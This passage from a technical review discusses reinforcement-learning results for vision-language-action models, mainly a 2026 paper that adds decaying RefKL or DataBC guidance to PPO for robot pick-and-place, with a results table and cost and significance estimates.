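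Training raised the untuned VLM's score by 8.2 points, 5.4 from SFT and 2.8 from KLTDPO. If each average covers five runs, as the learning curves do, KLTDPO's lead over SFT is about six standard errors, but its 1.1-point lead over the planning code is only about 1.5 standard errors. The agent guided by KLTDPO found its first diamond after 3.38 million steps, and the one guided by planning code after 3.71 million, but both had low success rates on the hardest achievements.

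The 5 million steps in this comparison leave out the 90 million used to build the dataset, enough to train 18 more agents for 5 million steps each. For a single agent, a fairer baseline would be a PPO agent trained for 95 million steps. The dataset makes more sense if many later agents use the same VLM, because it only has to be built once. Collecting that many steps was also practical only because small networks chose the actions in a very fast game. At the speed of the PPO run in *ROAD-VLA*, 90 million steps would take 112 days on one H100.

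### PPO with temporary guidance from demonstrations

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) combine offline and online training in a single loss. They use the OpenVLA model and pick-and-place benchmark of Liu and colleagues, with demonstrations as the offline data.

They first train a reference model by SFT on 2,000 demonstrations, an eighth of the number behind the original SFT baseline. PPO then starts from the lightly warmed-up OpenVLA model with an extra term in its loss:

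loss = PPO loss + β × guidance

The guidance is either RefKL, the KL divergence between the reference model and the current model in the situations that PPO visits, or DataBC, the ordinary imitation loss on the stored demonstrations. In RefKL's best setting, β is 0.6 for the first 100,000 environment steps, then falls steadily to zero at 300,000. After that, training continues with PPO alone.

RefKL can guide the arm even after a mistake, because the reference model gives action probabilities for any situation the arm reaches, whereas DataBC covers only situations in the demonstrations. Those probabilities may be poor guides in unfamiliar situations, which is one reason to phase RefKL out.

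The table gives success rates under the training conditions and under three kinds of change.

| Training | Environment steps | Familiar | New positions and poses | New objects and wording | New visuals | Average over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| PPO starting from the SFT model | 1 million | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% | 69% |
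| PPO with DataBC | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with RefKL | 1 million | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

RefKL matched the longer PPO run on average with half the environment steps. It scored three points lower on new positions and poses, the kind of change where PPO has its largest advantage over SFT. That difference is at most about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

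Running PPO from the SFT model, the standard recipe, did well on familiar tasks and new visuals but reached only 51 per cent on new positions and poses, 16 points below PPO that didn't start from the SFT model. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that once the added parameters fit the demonstrations closely, PPO can't easily change how the arm moves.

The strength of the guidance mattered a great deal. With RefKL at 1 million steps, an initial β of 0.3 gave 82 per cent on familiar tasks and 63 per cent under changed conditions, while 0.1 gave 68 and 52 per cent. The results for 0.1 are worse than those for PPO with no guidance, which is odd because very weak guidance should give almost the same result as none. Variation between training runs is a likely cause, as each setting had only one or two runs. The comparison includes no setting above 0.6, so the best value may be higher. Keeping β at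 0.6 throughout gave 86 and 75 per cent and required the reference model to process every batch.

The saving of 1 million steps from 2,000 demonstrations is 500 steps per demonstration. At the speed of the PPO run in *ROAD-VLA*, that is 54 seconds of H100 time, before subtracting the time needed to train and run the reference model. A motion planner can easily produce a demonstration within that time, but a person who needs two minutes for each one would spend more time than the H100 saves. On a real robot, the same 500 steps would be about six 80-step episodes, each followed by a reset, so even slow human demonstrations could be worth collecting.

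RefKL needs only a reference model that assigns probabilities to actions, so a model trained with DPO could replace the SFT model. Poyarkov and colleagues didn't try this. Running PPO once with each reference, using the same demonstrations and number of environment steps, would show whether preference pairs add anything beyond imitation.
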